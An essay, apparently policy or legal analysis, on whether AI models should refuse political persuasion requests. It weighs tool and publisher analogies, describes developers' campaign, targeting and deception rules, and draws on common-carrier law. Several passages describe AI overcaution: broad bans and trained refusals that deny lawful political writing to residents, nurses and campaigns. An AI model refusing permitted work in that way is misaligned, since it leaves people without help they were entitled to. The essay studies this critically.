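# Should AI models refuse requests for political persuasion? What the law of carriers, printers and publishers suggests

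## The question, the two views and six test requests

Generative AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write text, produce pictures and draft plans on request. People ask them for political material, such as a stump speech, a leaflet against a rent cap or a drawing of a senator. A political persuasion request is a request for text, speech, images or a plan meant to influence other people's political views or votes. The companies that train the models and set their rules, here called developers, have their models decline some of these requests.

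According to Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), the Washington Post counted 39 US congressional candidates whose campaign-finance disclosures reported payments for an OpenAI subscription in the 2026 election cycle, despite the limits that leading AI companies set on campaign work. Whether those limits make sense is a new version of an old question. For about four centuries, lawmakers and judges have had to work out what people who carry, print, sell and publish other people's words owe to the speaker and to everyone else.

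### How a model comes to refuse

A model refuses a request when it declines all or part of it, whether or not it says so. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, also count as refusals answers that withhold only some of what the user asked for. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a study of Chinese-developed models, found that many political answers in Chinese sidestepped the request, for instance by pointing the user to official channels.

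A large language model learns how to handle sensitive requests mostly in training. It first learns to predict the next word from a vast body of text, and at that stage it will continue almost any text. The developer then trains it further on examples of good answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. Engineers took a prompt on a sensitive topic, attached the company's policy on that topic, and had a model reason through the policy before it answered. Another model removed the unsafe answers. The engineers then trained the new model on the remaining answers with the policy text removed, so that it learned to follow the policy without being shown it.

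In the next stage the model produced fresh answers, and scoring models rated each one between 0 and 1 for safety, *s*, and helpfulness, *h*. The reward was the product, *r* = *h* × *s*, so an answer that plainly broke the policy got zero, however helpful it was. A curt "I can't help with that" got a low reward because *h* was low. A refusal with a workable alternative got a higher one, which is why models now commonly decline one thing and offer another.

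OpenAI's older method judged requests by the user's apparent intent, with odd results. Its model o3 answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, then refused a blunter request for the same information. Yuan and colleagues tested topics such as crime, erotica, hate speech and private data, so their results apply only indirectly to politics. But intent is at least as hard to infer from a request for a campaign letter, which could be for a canvass, a civics class or a fraud.

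A written document guides the training. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its a constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the contents into hard rules, which neither users nor businesses building on the model can override, and defaults, which they can. Short sample exchanges show where the line is. Such a document is a target, and OpenAI concedes that training can lag behind it or teach something nobody intended. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six developers, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 an average adherence score of 79%, but a lower score on avoiding political manipulation.

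Filters are programs, separate from the model, that scan for forbidden material. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* explains that a match typically brings a warning or blocks the reply. OpenAI can also limit the account's access or close it. Account enforcement catches things that no single reply reveals, such as a fake grassroots campaign in which each comment is requested separately and each request looks harmless. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts originating in Russia that promoted a supposed expert community in Israel. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), its investigators started with some AI-generated social media posts, which led them to a website of copied academic work.

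A user whose request is refused usually cannot tell which of these mechanisms caused the refusal, and asking the model does not help. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, describes models that refused to write a flyer, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same kind of flyer against Donald Trump or King Charles III without mentioning any policy.

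The Board also explains why one developer's rule matters far beyond its own chatbot. The same model may run a bank's customer-service tool, a coding assistant and a small firm's writing app. Those businesses can add restrictions, but they may find it much harder to remove one that the developer trained into the model. Suppose a developer trained its model never to criticise a sitting mayor. A leaflet-writing app built on that model would probably avoid criticising the mayor too, and its users might never learn where the restriction came from.

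### The tool-neutrality view

On this view a model is an instrument. Its defenders differ about which instrument. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quotes, compares the maker of a model to the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor, who cannot ensure that nobody ever does harm with it. The James Madison Institute's *AI Free Speech and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* prefers the comparison with a conduit: users bring questions and documents, the model transforms them and draws on other people's material, and the whole looks much like a service that hosts or transmits content. Howard and the Institute were writing about regulation and liability, but the step from there to refusals is short. At full strength the argument runs:

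1. The user chooses the cause, the audience and the purpose, and decides whether to use the result.
2. The developer cannot know what becomes of the text. The same speech may serve a candidate, a debating class or an opponent rehearsing a rebuttal.
3. If a user does defame, defraud or harass someone, the law can reach that user, who knew the purpose.
4. Refusals fall mostly on lawful speakers, and hardest on those who cannot pay a speechwriter. Where a few companies supply most of the models, refusals also give those companies a say over which political arguments people get to make well.
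5. Therefore the model should carry out every lawful political persuasion request, whatever the opinion, and the user should answer for the result.

In *Treating Social Media Platforms Like Common Carriers*, Volokh (2021) had already raised the worry in premise 4 about social media companies, that they could turn economic power into political power. OpenAI also reasons this way in places. It expects AI to become something like "basic internet infrastructure" and gives that as a reason to keep hard rules few. Under OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the model answers a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods. The company classes any later abuse of such answers as human misuse, to be handled through action against the account.

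### The model-as-publisher view

The rival view starts from the choices a developer makes before a user types anything. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, treats the selection of training data, training objectives and guardrails as editorial choices like those the First Amendment protects when a newspaper or parade organiser makes them. Anthropic's constitution supports this view because it goes well beyond technical safety settings; Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, calls it "a detailed normative document". Barthold's strongest example is from early 2024, when Google's image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People blamed Google, as they would not blame a pencil manufacturer for a drawing, and Google changed the product.

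1. The developer selects the data, sets the objectives and writes the rules, and those choices shape what the model puts out on any political subject. A policy of never refusing is one of those choices too.
2. The user often supplies a sentence or two. The model composes the argument, picks the facts and finds the words.
3. Whoever selects and composes expression takes part in it, and may decline to take part.
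4. Whoever takes part in expression shares responsibility for the wrongs it does.
5. Therefore the developer may refuse political persuasion requests, and should answer for what its model puts out.

Someone can accept one half of that conclusion without the other. Barthold wants the publisher's freedom without most of the liability, and describes a legal duty of care over AI speech as "a duty to censor". *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2024) argues against blanket immunity for AI, but finds many obstacles to holding a model's maker liable in practice.

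The two views differ mainly over who composes the text. Unlike an AI model, a word processor has never supplied its user with an argument, which weakens premise 1 of the tool-neutrality view. But a newspaper editor can read every sentence before it runs and a developer cannot, so premise 4 of the publisher view would make the developer answerable for words that no one at the company has seen. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, does not pick a side. In The Deep View's *Why the First Amendment should protect AI speech*, she describes "two independent sets of editorial judgments", the user's and the developer's, meeting in each output. That description seems right, but it leaves open how to divide the responsibility, and the division may well differ between a request that dictates every point and one that gives only a candidate's name.

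### From carrier to author

The law has long classified intermediaries between speakers and audiences roughly by how much control they have over the content.

| Role | Control over content | Duties and liabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Common carrier, such as a telegraph company | Almost none | It must serve all comers without unjust discrimination, and it seldom answers for what the messages contain. |
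| Contract printer | Reproduces a customer's text for a fee, without editing it | The printer may usually turn a job away; rulers once punished printers for customers' words, while modern law mostly spares one who had no reason to suspect the text. |
| Distributor, such as a bookseller, library or newsagent | Chooses which works to stock | It may choose freely, and is usually liable only if it knew or should have known of the wrong. |
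| Publisher | Chooses and issues the content | It may reject anything, and it is liable for what it issues much as the author is. |
| Author | Writes the words | The author need not write for anyone, and answers first for what the words do. |

Further down the table, the duty to serve disappears and liability grows. The arrangement is a kind of bargain, in which a business that must serve everyone is not liable for what its customers say. Toolmakers, who sell presses or typewriters, fall outside this scale because they never handle a particular message.

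A model is hard to classify. It works to a customer's order, as a printer does, and handles more text than anyone could read, as a carrier does, but it composes sentences as an author does. Choosing one row and applying everything in it to models would settle the question by analogy alone.

### May, can and should

Much of the public argument confuses three questions. The first is whether a developer is legally free to refuse. In the United States, the search-engine cases hint at an answer. JD Supra's *Exploring First Amendment and Editorial Judgment Protections for Large Language Models* discusses one of them, *e-ventures v. Google*, in which a federal court likened Google's removal of websites from its results to a newspaper editor's decision about what to publish. The second question is whether the law can require a developer to serve or to refuse, and it may be able to require neither.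 The third is whether a developer should refuse, which is a policy question that would remain even if the two legal questions were settled.

A legal right to refuse does not show that refusing is wise. Barthold defends the right of the organisers of a Boston parade to exclude a gay group, a right the US Supreme Court upheld in 1995, but grants in a footnote that the organisers were "quite possibly" bigots. A newspaper may likewise throw out every letter from supporters of one party, though it would be a worse newspaper for doing so. Similarly, even if legislators could lawfully force developers to serve every campaign, that would not show that developers ought to do so when no law requires it.

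The legal categories bear on whether AI models should refuse these requests only through the reasons behind them. In *Smith v. California* (1959), which Barthold recounts, the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that held a bookseller responsible for an obscene book on his shelves. The Court reasoned that a bookseller who is responsible for every book will stock fewer of them, and the public will lose lawful books along with the unlawful one. Lawyers now call this collateral censorship. The same reasoning applies to any intermediary that handles more material than it can check and stands to lose more from one bad item than it gains from a good one. An AI developer may well be in that position.

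Reid (2024) traces common-carriage rules in US telecommunications since the Civil War and gives further support for relying on reasons rather than labels. Reid finds that courts and legislators have used the label "common carrier" in such varied ways that arguing over who deserves it distracts from the harder question of when government may interfere with speech. The same is true of the labels "publisher" and "tool".

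### Six test requests

Six requests make the question concrete.

1. A persuasive speech for a candidate, for a general audience.
2. A letter playing on a named neighbour's insecurities, to turn him against the mayor.
3. Five thousand campaign texts, each fitted to a voter's file and sent in the campaign's name.
4. Two hundred comments on a local issue, written as if by residents who do not exist.
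5. An obvious cartoon of a senator pocketing a bribe.
6. A photorealistic picture of the same senator pocketing the same bribe, which never happened.

Requests 1 and 2 are based on examples in OpenAI's Model Spec, where the model writes the speech and declines the letter. Both are meant to change a vote, but the letter is written for one reader and plays on his weaknesses. It is not obvious which of those differences should count, since a canvasser who tells a bus driver about the mayor's transport plan also fits the message to the person.

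Requests 3 and 4 both involve large numbers of messages. The campaign texts carry their sender's name, so a voter who dislikes the message knows whom to blame. The comments hide their source and make the view seem more widely held than it is, which makes them an influence operation even if every statement about the local issue is true. Requests 5 and 6 involve the same accusation against the same senator, but only the photorealistic picture could be mistaken for a record of the event.

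Under the tool-neutrality view, the model would produce all six wherever the law allows them, including the fake comments from two hundred invented residents. Under the model-as-publisher view, the developer could refuse all six, including the speech and the cartoon. Fear of liability might lead the developer to refuse the forged photograph, but it would give the developer little reason to treat the campaign's signed texts differently from the fake comments.

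## What the main developers' rules allow and forbid

Each developer permits some political persuasion and forbids some, so its rules fall somewhere between serving all six test requests and refusing all six. The companies disagree about what makes a request objectionable. Most of these rules are terms of use, which bind the customer, so they are better evidence of what a company intends than of how its model behaves.

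### OpenAI's limit on scale

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "political campaigning" without elaboration, in the same line as lobbying, election interference and "demobilization" (efforts to keep people from voting). Read literally, the ban covers a stump speech, but the Model Spec gives one as an example of a request the model should carry out. In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) pointed out a similar mismatch between the formal ban and OpenAI's election statement, in which the company objects only to campaign messaging at scale.

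OpenAI's help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* removes most of the conflict. It defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, whether the advocacy is direct or implied. The limit applies to individual volunteers as well as official campaigns.

Under this definition a campaign can use OpenAI's models for internal memos, summaries of polling, data analysis, event logistics and legal compliance. Someone can also get help with a speech, a script or a slogan if a person will deliver the words. The company forbids campaign emails, text messages, robocalls, social media posts and comments, personalised advertisements, and chatbots that talk to voters. It also forbids using a model to work out which voter should receive which message. A campaign that uses a model to write different messages for different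 voters or groups breaks the rule even if staff check every message before it goes out.

OpenAI gives no number for "scaled". The article also doesn't define lobbying, which matters because its definition of campaigning covers only candidates, parties and ballot measures. For example, fifty posts written for a landlords' association against a rent cap would be campaign messaging if the cap were on the ballot. If it were only before the city council, the posts would fall outside that definition but might still count as lobbying.

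OpenAI's stated reason for limiting scaled messaging is that the public, civil society and governments need "more time to adapt to AI". *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) likewise says that norms for AI in politics are still forming, so for now the company keeps the limit and accepts no political advertisements. This reasoning does not depend on anything being wrong with the messages, and the ban covers a true, signed and courteous text message as well as a dishonest one. It is also an argument for a temporary limit, but neither document gives a date or test for lifting it.

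The limit is hardest to apply when a volunteer asks for one email and sends it to 10,000 people. The model writes one message, and a person reads, approves and sends it. That resembles the "human-directed work" OpenAI says it supports, and its election statement lists "everyday writing" among the acceptable uses for campaigns. But an email is not delivered aloud, and campaign emails come first in the list of forbidden products.

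The answer depends on whether "scaled" refers to the number of texts or the number of readers. If it refers to readers, it is odd that OpenAI allows a speech that ten million people may watch. If it refers to texts, one email should not count. The list suggests that OpenAI would forbid the email anyway, perhaps because it treats the channel as a rough sign of automation. Unlike a speech, an email can be sent to a list of addresses without a person delivering it. Judging by channel makes the rule easier to apply, but it also forbids the work of a volunteer who automates only what mailing software has automated for decades.

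### OpenAI's limit on targeting

OpenAI's Model Spec also has a hard rule about audience, which forbids advice or content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". The model may write political material for a broad audience, whatever the party or topic, unless the material exploits the traits of a particular person or group.

It is unclear how much the word "manipulate" narrows the rule, which in effect seems to forbid political targeting in general. One of OpenAI's examples of a forbidden request is an advertisement that plays on young Americans' fears about the Chinese Communist Party, which many people would call manipulative. Another is a letter to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. That letter could consist entirely of honest argument, but OpenAI forbids it because of its audience. OpenAI says that as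 its models become more persuasive, it is taking a cautious approach and restricting help with messages and strategies for specific audiences.

OpenAI illustrates the rule with four examples, including the candidate's speech and the letter to the neighbour. In another, a user wants social media posts that will stir anti-government feeling among 18- to 25-year-olds in Great Britain by stressing their economic anxieties. OpenAI says the model should decline and offer posts about personal finance and the UK economy for a broad audience. That would hardly help the user, who wanted to criticise a government. Someone who asked for the same criticism without mentioning an age group would probably get it.

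In the remaining example, a man tells the model that he is 41, has two young daughters, cares about AI policy and is thinking of voting for Candidate X. He wants to test his beliefs and asks the model to change his view. OpenAI wants the model to say that it cannot engage in tailored political persuasion, then to offer information relevant to his interests and the general case for the other candidate. OpenAI considers both a flat refusal and an argument built around his concerns to be mistakes. Its reason for ruling out the tailored argument is that if the model complied, anyone could get a tailored message by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.

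The compromise only partly addresses that worry. In OpenAI's sample answer, the model still selects information for a parent of young daughters, so an impostor learns which subjects to raise and can combine them with the general arguments himself. Because the model cannot check that the person consenting is the one being targeted, OpenAI has chosen to give the honest user less than a well-informed friend would, even though his consent removes the usual objection to targeting.

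A rule about audiences is also hard to apply to ordinary politics. OpenAI presumably does not mean to forbid a leaflet about pensions aimed mainly at pensioners. But if the user says who the leaflet is for, as a good client would, the request starts to resemble the ones on the forbidden list.

The wording above dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions of the Model Spec. The December 2025 revision added principles for users under 18, and the August 2026 revision dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises and how a model should describe its own limits. OpenAI mentions no change to the targeting rule in either note, but both revisions also included small edits that it did not list.

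OpenAI has one limit in its terms of use and another in the document that guides training. It probably divides them for the practical reason that a model can read the words "my neighbour John" in a request but cannot see the mailing list a message will go to.

### Anthropic's move from a campaign ban to a deception rule

Anthropic began with the broadest ban. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), effective from June of that year, barred users from promoting "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position", and from asking for votes, money or public support for a political entity. It also barred lobbying, including direct communication with officials to influence a policy. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) repeated the ban a month before the presidential election and added targeted political campaigns to the prohibited uses.

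This rule restricted subject matter, and its wording was broad. A resident who wanted help with a letter to the local paper supporting a cycle lane was promoting an issue, and a nurse who wrote to her legislator about hospital staffing was lobbying. Neither had misled anyone, singled anyone out or sent anything in bulk.

A limit on subject matter also requires someone to decide what counts as political. A mayor's press office might ask for a release praising the city's road repairs, while a challenger asks for a leaflet complaining that the repairs are late. The leaflet is obviously campaign material, but the release could pass for public information. A ban that looks neutral between parties may therefore favour incumbents.

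Anthropic gave up the blanket ban after about fifteen months. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that the ban had seemed appropriate while the risks of AI-generated content to democratic processes were unknown. Anthropic still took those risks seriously, but users had complained that the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. From 15 September 2025 it prohibited only uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or involved voter and campaign targeting. The new policy barred personalised targeting based on individual profiles or data, and lobbying only where it relied on false or fabricated information.

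Anthropic's 2024 ban rested on much the same caution as OpenAI's present limits. Anthropic later concluded that such a broad rule burdened legitimate users too much, though it did not announce that the risks had turned out to be small. By April 2026 it had reversed its view of ordinary campaign work. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives "creating campaign content" as an example of the legitimate requests that Claude should carry out in the company's election tests.

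The policy now in force is narrower again. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, gives its effective date as 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* no longer contains any clause against voter targeting or against lobbying as such. Most of the remaining political clauses concern deception. Users may not:

- invent people, accounts or organisations to mislead others about where a message comes from or "how widely a view is held";
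- hide who sponsors content meant to influence the public or officials;
- send voters or officials automated messages at scale that conceal their artificial origin;
- fabricate statements or endorsements by real candidates;
- spread false or misleading information about candidates, parties, policies or voting;
- discourage people from voting through deception or intimidation.

In 2025 Anthropic described the activity banned by its old targeting rule as "misleading or invasive", and privacy clauses still ban some of the invasive kind. Users may not, for instance, gather private information without permission or infer someone's political opinions from biometric data such as a face. But none of these clauses stops a campaign from using a lawfully obtained voter file to write a different, truthful message for each person on it.

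Anthropic also states that its prohibitions do not exclude any industry as such, so a campaign consultancy or lobbying firm can presumably be a customer. It requires public-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI. A campaign that made this disclosure could apparently run a chatbot for voters on Claude, whereas OpenAI forbids such chatbots outright.

The ban on deception is the easiest of these limits to defend, since hardly anyone claims a right to submit comments from 200 invented residents. It is harder to apply when the residents are real. Suppose a residents' association asks an AI model for 200 differently worded comments, and 200 members each read one, agree with it, sign it and send it to the council. The people and their opinions are real, but a councillor who receives 200 distinct letters may suppose that 200 people cared enough to write one. Under Anthropic's terms, the comments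 seem acceptable if the association is open about its part. The same comments break the rule on hidden sponsorship if a construction firm secretly paid for the drafting.

The clause on "misleading" political information raises a different difficulty, because what people consider misleading can depend on their politics. A fabricated quotation is false whoever reads it, but if a leaflet claims that the mayor's budget will bankrupt the city, her supporters will call it misleading and her opponents will call it a fair warning. A developer that enforces the clause strictly has its model judge campaign claims, so any political lean in the model would affect who gets help. Deception about who is speaking is much easier to identify without taking sides than deception about what a policy will do.

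### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large developers have published less about political text. Bernard compared their positions in June 2026. Google's elections page referred to its policies for search, advertising and YouTube, but did not discuss specific limits on using Gemini to make deceptive content. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibit creating or promoting disinformation. Meta's 2026 election statement did not mention safeguards for Llama or the Meta AI assistant.

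Bernard found no clear election policy at xAI, the developer of Grok, and cited a San Francisco Standard report that Grok readily endorsed candidates. Endorsing a candidate in the model's own voice differs from writing a speech that a user has requested, and a developer could sensibly allow one and forbid the other. Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, still limits subject matter by prohibiting use for political campaigns.

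### Four places to draw the line

Between them, developers have based their limits on subject matter, audience, scale and deception. The table applies their rules to the four test requests for text. It leaves out Google and xAI because Bernard's comparison includes no rule from either company that is specific enough to apply.

| Rules | Where the line falls | 1. Speech for a candidate | 2. Letter playing on a neighbour's insecurities | 3. 5,000 texts fitted to voters' files | 4. 200 comments from invented residents |
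|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2024 | Subject matter | Forbidden | Probably forbidden, as advocacy of a political position | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| OpenAI, Model Spec | Audience | Allowed | Forbidden | Probably forbidden; unclear if the texts are tailored but not manipulative | Outside the targeting rule |
| OpenAI, usage policies | Scale | Allowed if a person will deliver it | Not scaled, but probably caught by a general ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities | Forbidden | Forbidden |
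| Anthropic, November 2026 | Deception | Allowed if not misleading | Unclear; no targeting clause, though a ban on humiliating or bullying people might apply | Probably allowed if truthful; unclear whether each text must disclose the use of AI | Forbidden |
| Meta, terms for Llama | Disinformation | Probably allowed | Unclear | Unclear | Probably forbidden |

The current rules agree on the speech and largely on the comments from invented residents. The targeting rule fails to cover those comments only because they aren't addressed to anyone in particular. OpenAI's usage policies list fake comments among forbidden campaign uses, and their general ban on deceit would apply even if the local issue never reached a ballot.

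The developers' rules differ on the letter and the campaign texts. A campaign manager who sent the 5,000 truthful texts would break OpenAI's terms, but probably not Anthropic's. The developers disagree about whether it is wrong to tailor an honest message to its reader, or to do so thousands of times. OpenAI forbids the practice as a precaution, while Anthropic has dropped its rule against it. A campaign can switch to another developer, so OpenAI's limit may affect which model writes the texts more than whether voters receive them.

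The four lines also differ in how well a model can apply them. The subject of a request is usually plain from its wording, and the audience often is too. Scale and deception depend largely on facts outside the conversation. A user who wants a comment from "a worried parent on Mill Road" may be that parent, a neighbour helping her, or someone inventing 200 such commenters. A developer can tell these users apart better through account enforcement than through the model's refusals. If it relies on refusals instead, it will be tempted to have the model refuse whatever it can recognise, which would deny help to real parents as well as impostors.

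## Common carriers, who must serve everyone and seldom answer for the message

A telephone company may not disconnect a campaign office because it dislikes the candidate. It would also struggle to justify refusing service because the public needs time to adapt to the technology, which is the reason OpenAI gives for its limit on campaign messages. The duty to serve everyone is much older than the telephone and began with trades unrelated to speech.

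### From the blacksmith to the telephone

In *Lane v. Cotton* (1701), a man sued England's postmasters general after government bills went missing from a letter in the post. He lost, but the dissent by the chief justice, Sir John Holt, had a more lasting influence than the judgment. Holt said that a traveller could sue a smith who refused to shoe his horse, because the smith had "made profession of a trade which is for the public good". He said the same of an innkeeper who turned away a guest when he had a bed free, and of a carrier who refused a suitable parcel when his horses had room.

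Two years later, in *Coggs v. Bernard*, Holt set out what a carrier owed once he had taken the goods. However careful he had been, the carrier had to make good any loss not caused by God or the king's enemies, since he could otherwise conspire with thieves and then blame them. A carrier originally had to accept a parcel, then, and answer to its owner almost as an insurer would. It became pressing to decide whether he also answered to outsiders for what a message said only when the telegraph arrived.

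Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century judge, reasoned from the customer's lack of choice. He wrote that the owner of a port's only wharf could not charge whatever he liked, because the wharf was "affected with a public interest". In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the US Supreme Court borrowed the phrase to uphold a cap on what Chicago's grain elevators charged for storage. Nine firms controlled the city's fourteen elevators and agreed their prices among themselves. *Munn* gave American legislators a general reason to regulate a business that the public could not avoid, though the case was about prices rather than refusals to serve.

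Legislators imposed duties on telegraph companies without waiting for judges to decide whether they were carriers. A New York statute of 1848, quoted in Reid's *Uncommon Carriage* (2024), required companies to handle everyone's telegrams "with impartiality and good faith" and in the order received, though newspapers could arrange priority for news of general interest. The Pacific Telegraph Act of 1860, which subsidised a line to California, also required impartial transmission in order of receipt, with priority for the federal government's messages. As Volokh notes, the Supreme Court explained in 1894 that telegraph companies had to serve all customers alike but did not bear a carrier's full liability, so Holt's strict liability for losses did not apply to them. A federal court's statement in *Nye v. Western Union Tel* that the law imposed on the telegraph "the duties of common carrier" was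 therefore only half true.

Congress formally made interstate telegraph and telephone companies common carriers in 1910, and the Communications Act of 1934 forbids them "unjust or unreasonable discrimination". Under these rules, Volokh writes, Verizon cannot cancel the Ku Klux Klan's recruiting number, even if the Klan advertises it and the company can learn its purpose without listening in. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Social Media Platforms as Common Carriers?* quotes the rationale from a 1944 Pennsylvania case that utilities and carriers "are not the censors of public or private morals". Reid cites a 1955 Alabama decision that applied the duty against a telephone company that had denied May Pike a line, using as a pretext an allegation that Louis Pike ran a bar for Black customers.

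The word "unreasonable" leaves carriers some discretion. According to Reid, regulators and courts ask whether two customers wanted a like service, whether the company gave them different terms, and whether it can justify the difference. If a developer were a carrier and its model wrote a speech for one mayoral candidate but refused the same request from her rival, the developer would need a strong justification. A refusal to write bulk messages for any campaign is harder to judge, because the answer depends on which customers are compared. The developer treats rival campaigns alike, but a campaign has grounds for complaint if a shoe shop can order 5,000 promotional texts and the campaign cannot.

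### Four grounds for the duty, tried on a model

Most businesses may choose their customers, so a duty to serve everyone needs a reason. Reid, building on the legal scholar Christopher Yoo, argues that none of the usual reasons distinguishes the businesses that the law treats as carriers from those it doesn't. Hale's phrase about the public interest could describe almost any enterprise. Being in the transport or communications industry is not enough either, since policymakers have deregulated airlines and trucking, and Congress excluded broadcasters from the start. In Reid's view, classifying a business as a carrier generally does little more than declare an intent to regulate it.

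Holt based the smith's duty on his having offered his services to the public, which lawyers call "holding out". ChatGPT seems to meet this condition, since it is open to nearly anyone who accepts the standard terms. But those terms exclude some uses, and judges disagree about whether that matters. In litigation over social media, Judge Andrew Oldham of the Fifth Circuit reasoned that a company serves the public if it offers everyone the same terms. The Eleventh Circuit reasoned instead that a company whose terms forbid some messages is deciding case by case what to publish. Volokh considers it a matter of degree and points out that social media companies make individual decisions about only a tiny fraction of posts. By that measure, a model looks less like a common carrier than a social media company does, because its developer has trained it to assess every request.

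Reid's deeper objection is that this reason for requiring carriers to serve everyone is circular. The duty not to discriminate applies only to businesses that already serve everyone, so a business that discriminates is not a carrier and may go on discriminating. The problem arose in the dispute over the 2015 net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking lawful content. Judge Sri Srinivasan accepted that a provider could escape the rules by openly selling a filtered service. Then-Judge Brett Kavanaugh objected that this reduced the duty to a "simple prohibition against false advertising".

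The circular definition gives a perverse result when applied to models. OpenAI has announced that it does not serve campaigns that want messages at scale, so it has never held itself out as serving them. Anthropic moved closer to owing campaigns a duty when it dropped its ban on campaign work. If a developer can escape a duty by refusing more, the duty is a poor guide to how much it should refuse. Reid does allow that customers may restrain a business where the definition fails to. No internet provider had gone on record as wanting to sell a filtered service, perhaps because its subscribers would have been furious. Users' complaints had a somewhat similar effect on Anthropic.

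Market power is a better ground. If a few companies supply something people need, and a customer turned away by one has nowhere else to go, a private refusal works much like a ban. The first premise is roughly true of models. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a Vanderbilt University report, cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta together took 96% of what businesses spent on access to models. The second premise is doubtful, at least for now. A campaign that OpenAI turns away can try Anthropic or, with some technical skill, download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines.

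Market power would be a much stronger reason to impose a duty to serve if the leading developers all refused the same thing. If they had all adopted Anthropic's 2024 policy, a resident who wanted help with a letter about a cycle lane might have found no major model that would write it. A moderate ban that every company copies does more harm than one company's eccentric ban. But market power does not explain current law. Reid observes that dominant candymakers and eyeglass sellers owe no duty to serve, while Volokh points out that cell phone companies owe one despite fierce competition. Reid still considers monopoly a compelling policy reason for imposing carriage rules, even though it is a flawed way to define a common carrier.

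The third ground, public privilege, holds that carriers owe the duty in return for a government favour. The company that built the Pacific telegraph received a subsidy and the use of public land, and in return it had to serve the public impartially. No one has granted AI developers a comparable franchise. The blogger vrypan (2026) argues instead, in *LLMs should be common carriers*, that neutrality should be "part of the bargain" because models learned from centuries of humanity's writing and research. But novelists also learn from centuries of other people's books, and they have no duty to write for everyone who asks. Congress could create an exchange. Volokh considers one for social media, in which companies would keep their statutory immunity only for services that they agree to run as carriers. Such a deal might be sensible, but the fact that Congress could offer it does not show that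 developers already owe the duty.

The last ground is indifference to content. Volokh argues that people read the *Los Angeles Times* partly because its editors throw out nonsense, so a newspaper that had to print everything would be useless. Nobody wants a telephone company to filter out nonsense. A model looks much more like the newspaper here, because its users want it to pick good arguments, leave out bad ones and detect when a sentence will offend the audience.

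The comparison with a newspaper, though, conflates two kinds of judgment. Someone who asks for a candidate's speech wants the model's judgment about how to write it, not about whether the candidate deserves to win. A good speechwriter can care about the prose and be indifferent to the party, and OpenAI's rule for broad-audience writing comes close to that. Such indifference doesn't support a duty to write everything, but it does support a narrower duty. A developer that offers to write for any side should not decide whom to help based on the customer's opinions.

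### What carriers get in return

Because telegraph companies had a duty to serve, a sender could sue if a clerk refused a libellous telegram, but the person it defamed could sue for libel if the clerk sent it. As late as 1929, when the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided *Flynn v. Reinke*, it found only a handful of precedents, and most seemed to hold companies liable for merely transmitting a libel. The court nevertheless sided with Western Union in the case, which concerned a telegram accusing a man of embezzlement.

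Carriers have never had complete immunity for the messages they transmit. Reid describes a split among the courts. In 1940 the First Circuit recognised an implied duty to carry defamatory telegrams, in a case about an attack on a political candidate, while other courts held companies liable if they knew what they were sending. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, proposed a compromise. Under its rule, a utility with a duty to transmit messages may send even an "obviously defamatory" one, unless the employee who transmits it knows or has reason to know that the sender has no legal excuse, such as a legitimate interest in giving a warning. The Fourth Circuit quoted the Restatement in *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. Lesesne* (1950), where a telegram had told the director of a state health board that no "Democratic politician" could cover up a death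 that the telegram blamed on his assistant.

Telephone companies did better, as in the New York Court of Appeals' *Anderson v. New York Tel. Co* (1974). Donald Jackson used his weekly radio broadcast to urge listeners to dial two numbers, where a recording accused Leroy Anderson, a bishop in western New York, of fathering children by women and girls in his church. Jackson leased the playback equipment from the telephone company. Anderson showed the company a letter from the county's social services department, which had no record of him as a father. A manager listened to the recording and said he would try to get Jackson to stop, but Jackson continued and added new accusations.

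The telephone company won, even though it knew about the messages. Judge Domenick Gabrielli wrote in a concurring opinion that a company publishes a libel only if it has "a direct hand" in spreading it. He reasoned that IBM would not be liable for a libel that someone typed on a leased typewriter, and that the telephone company had even less control over its equipment.

In *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co*, the court adopted Justice Witmer's dissent from the lower appeal court, in which he had imagined a case much closer to politics. Party workers telephone voters and read a script that criticises an official, who complains to the telephone company that parts of it are untrue. If the company had to act on such complaints, it would have to monitor the calls, investigate the script's claims and, if it disbelieved them, cut off the party's telephones. If the company judged wrongly, it could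 pay damages later, but the party would already have lost the chance to reach the voters.

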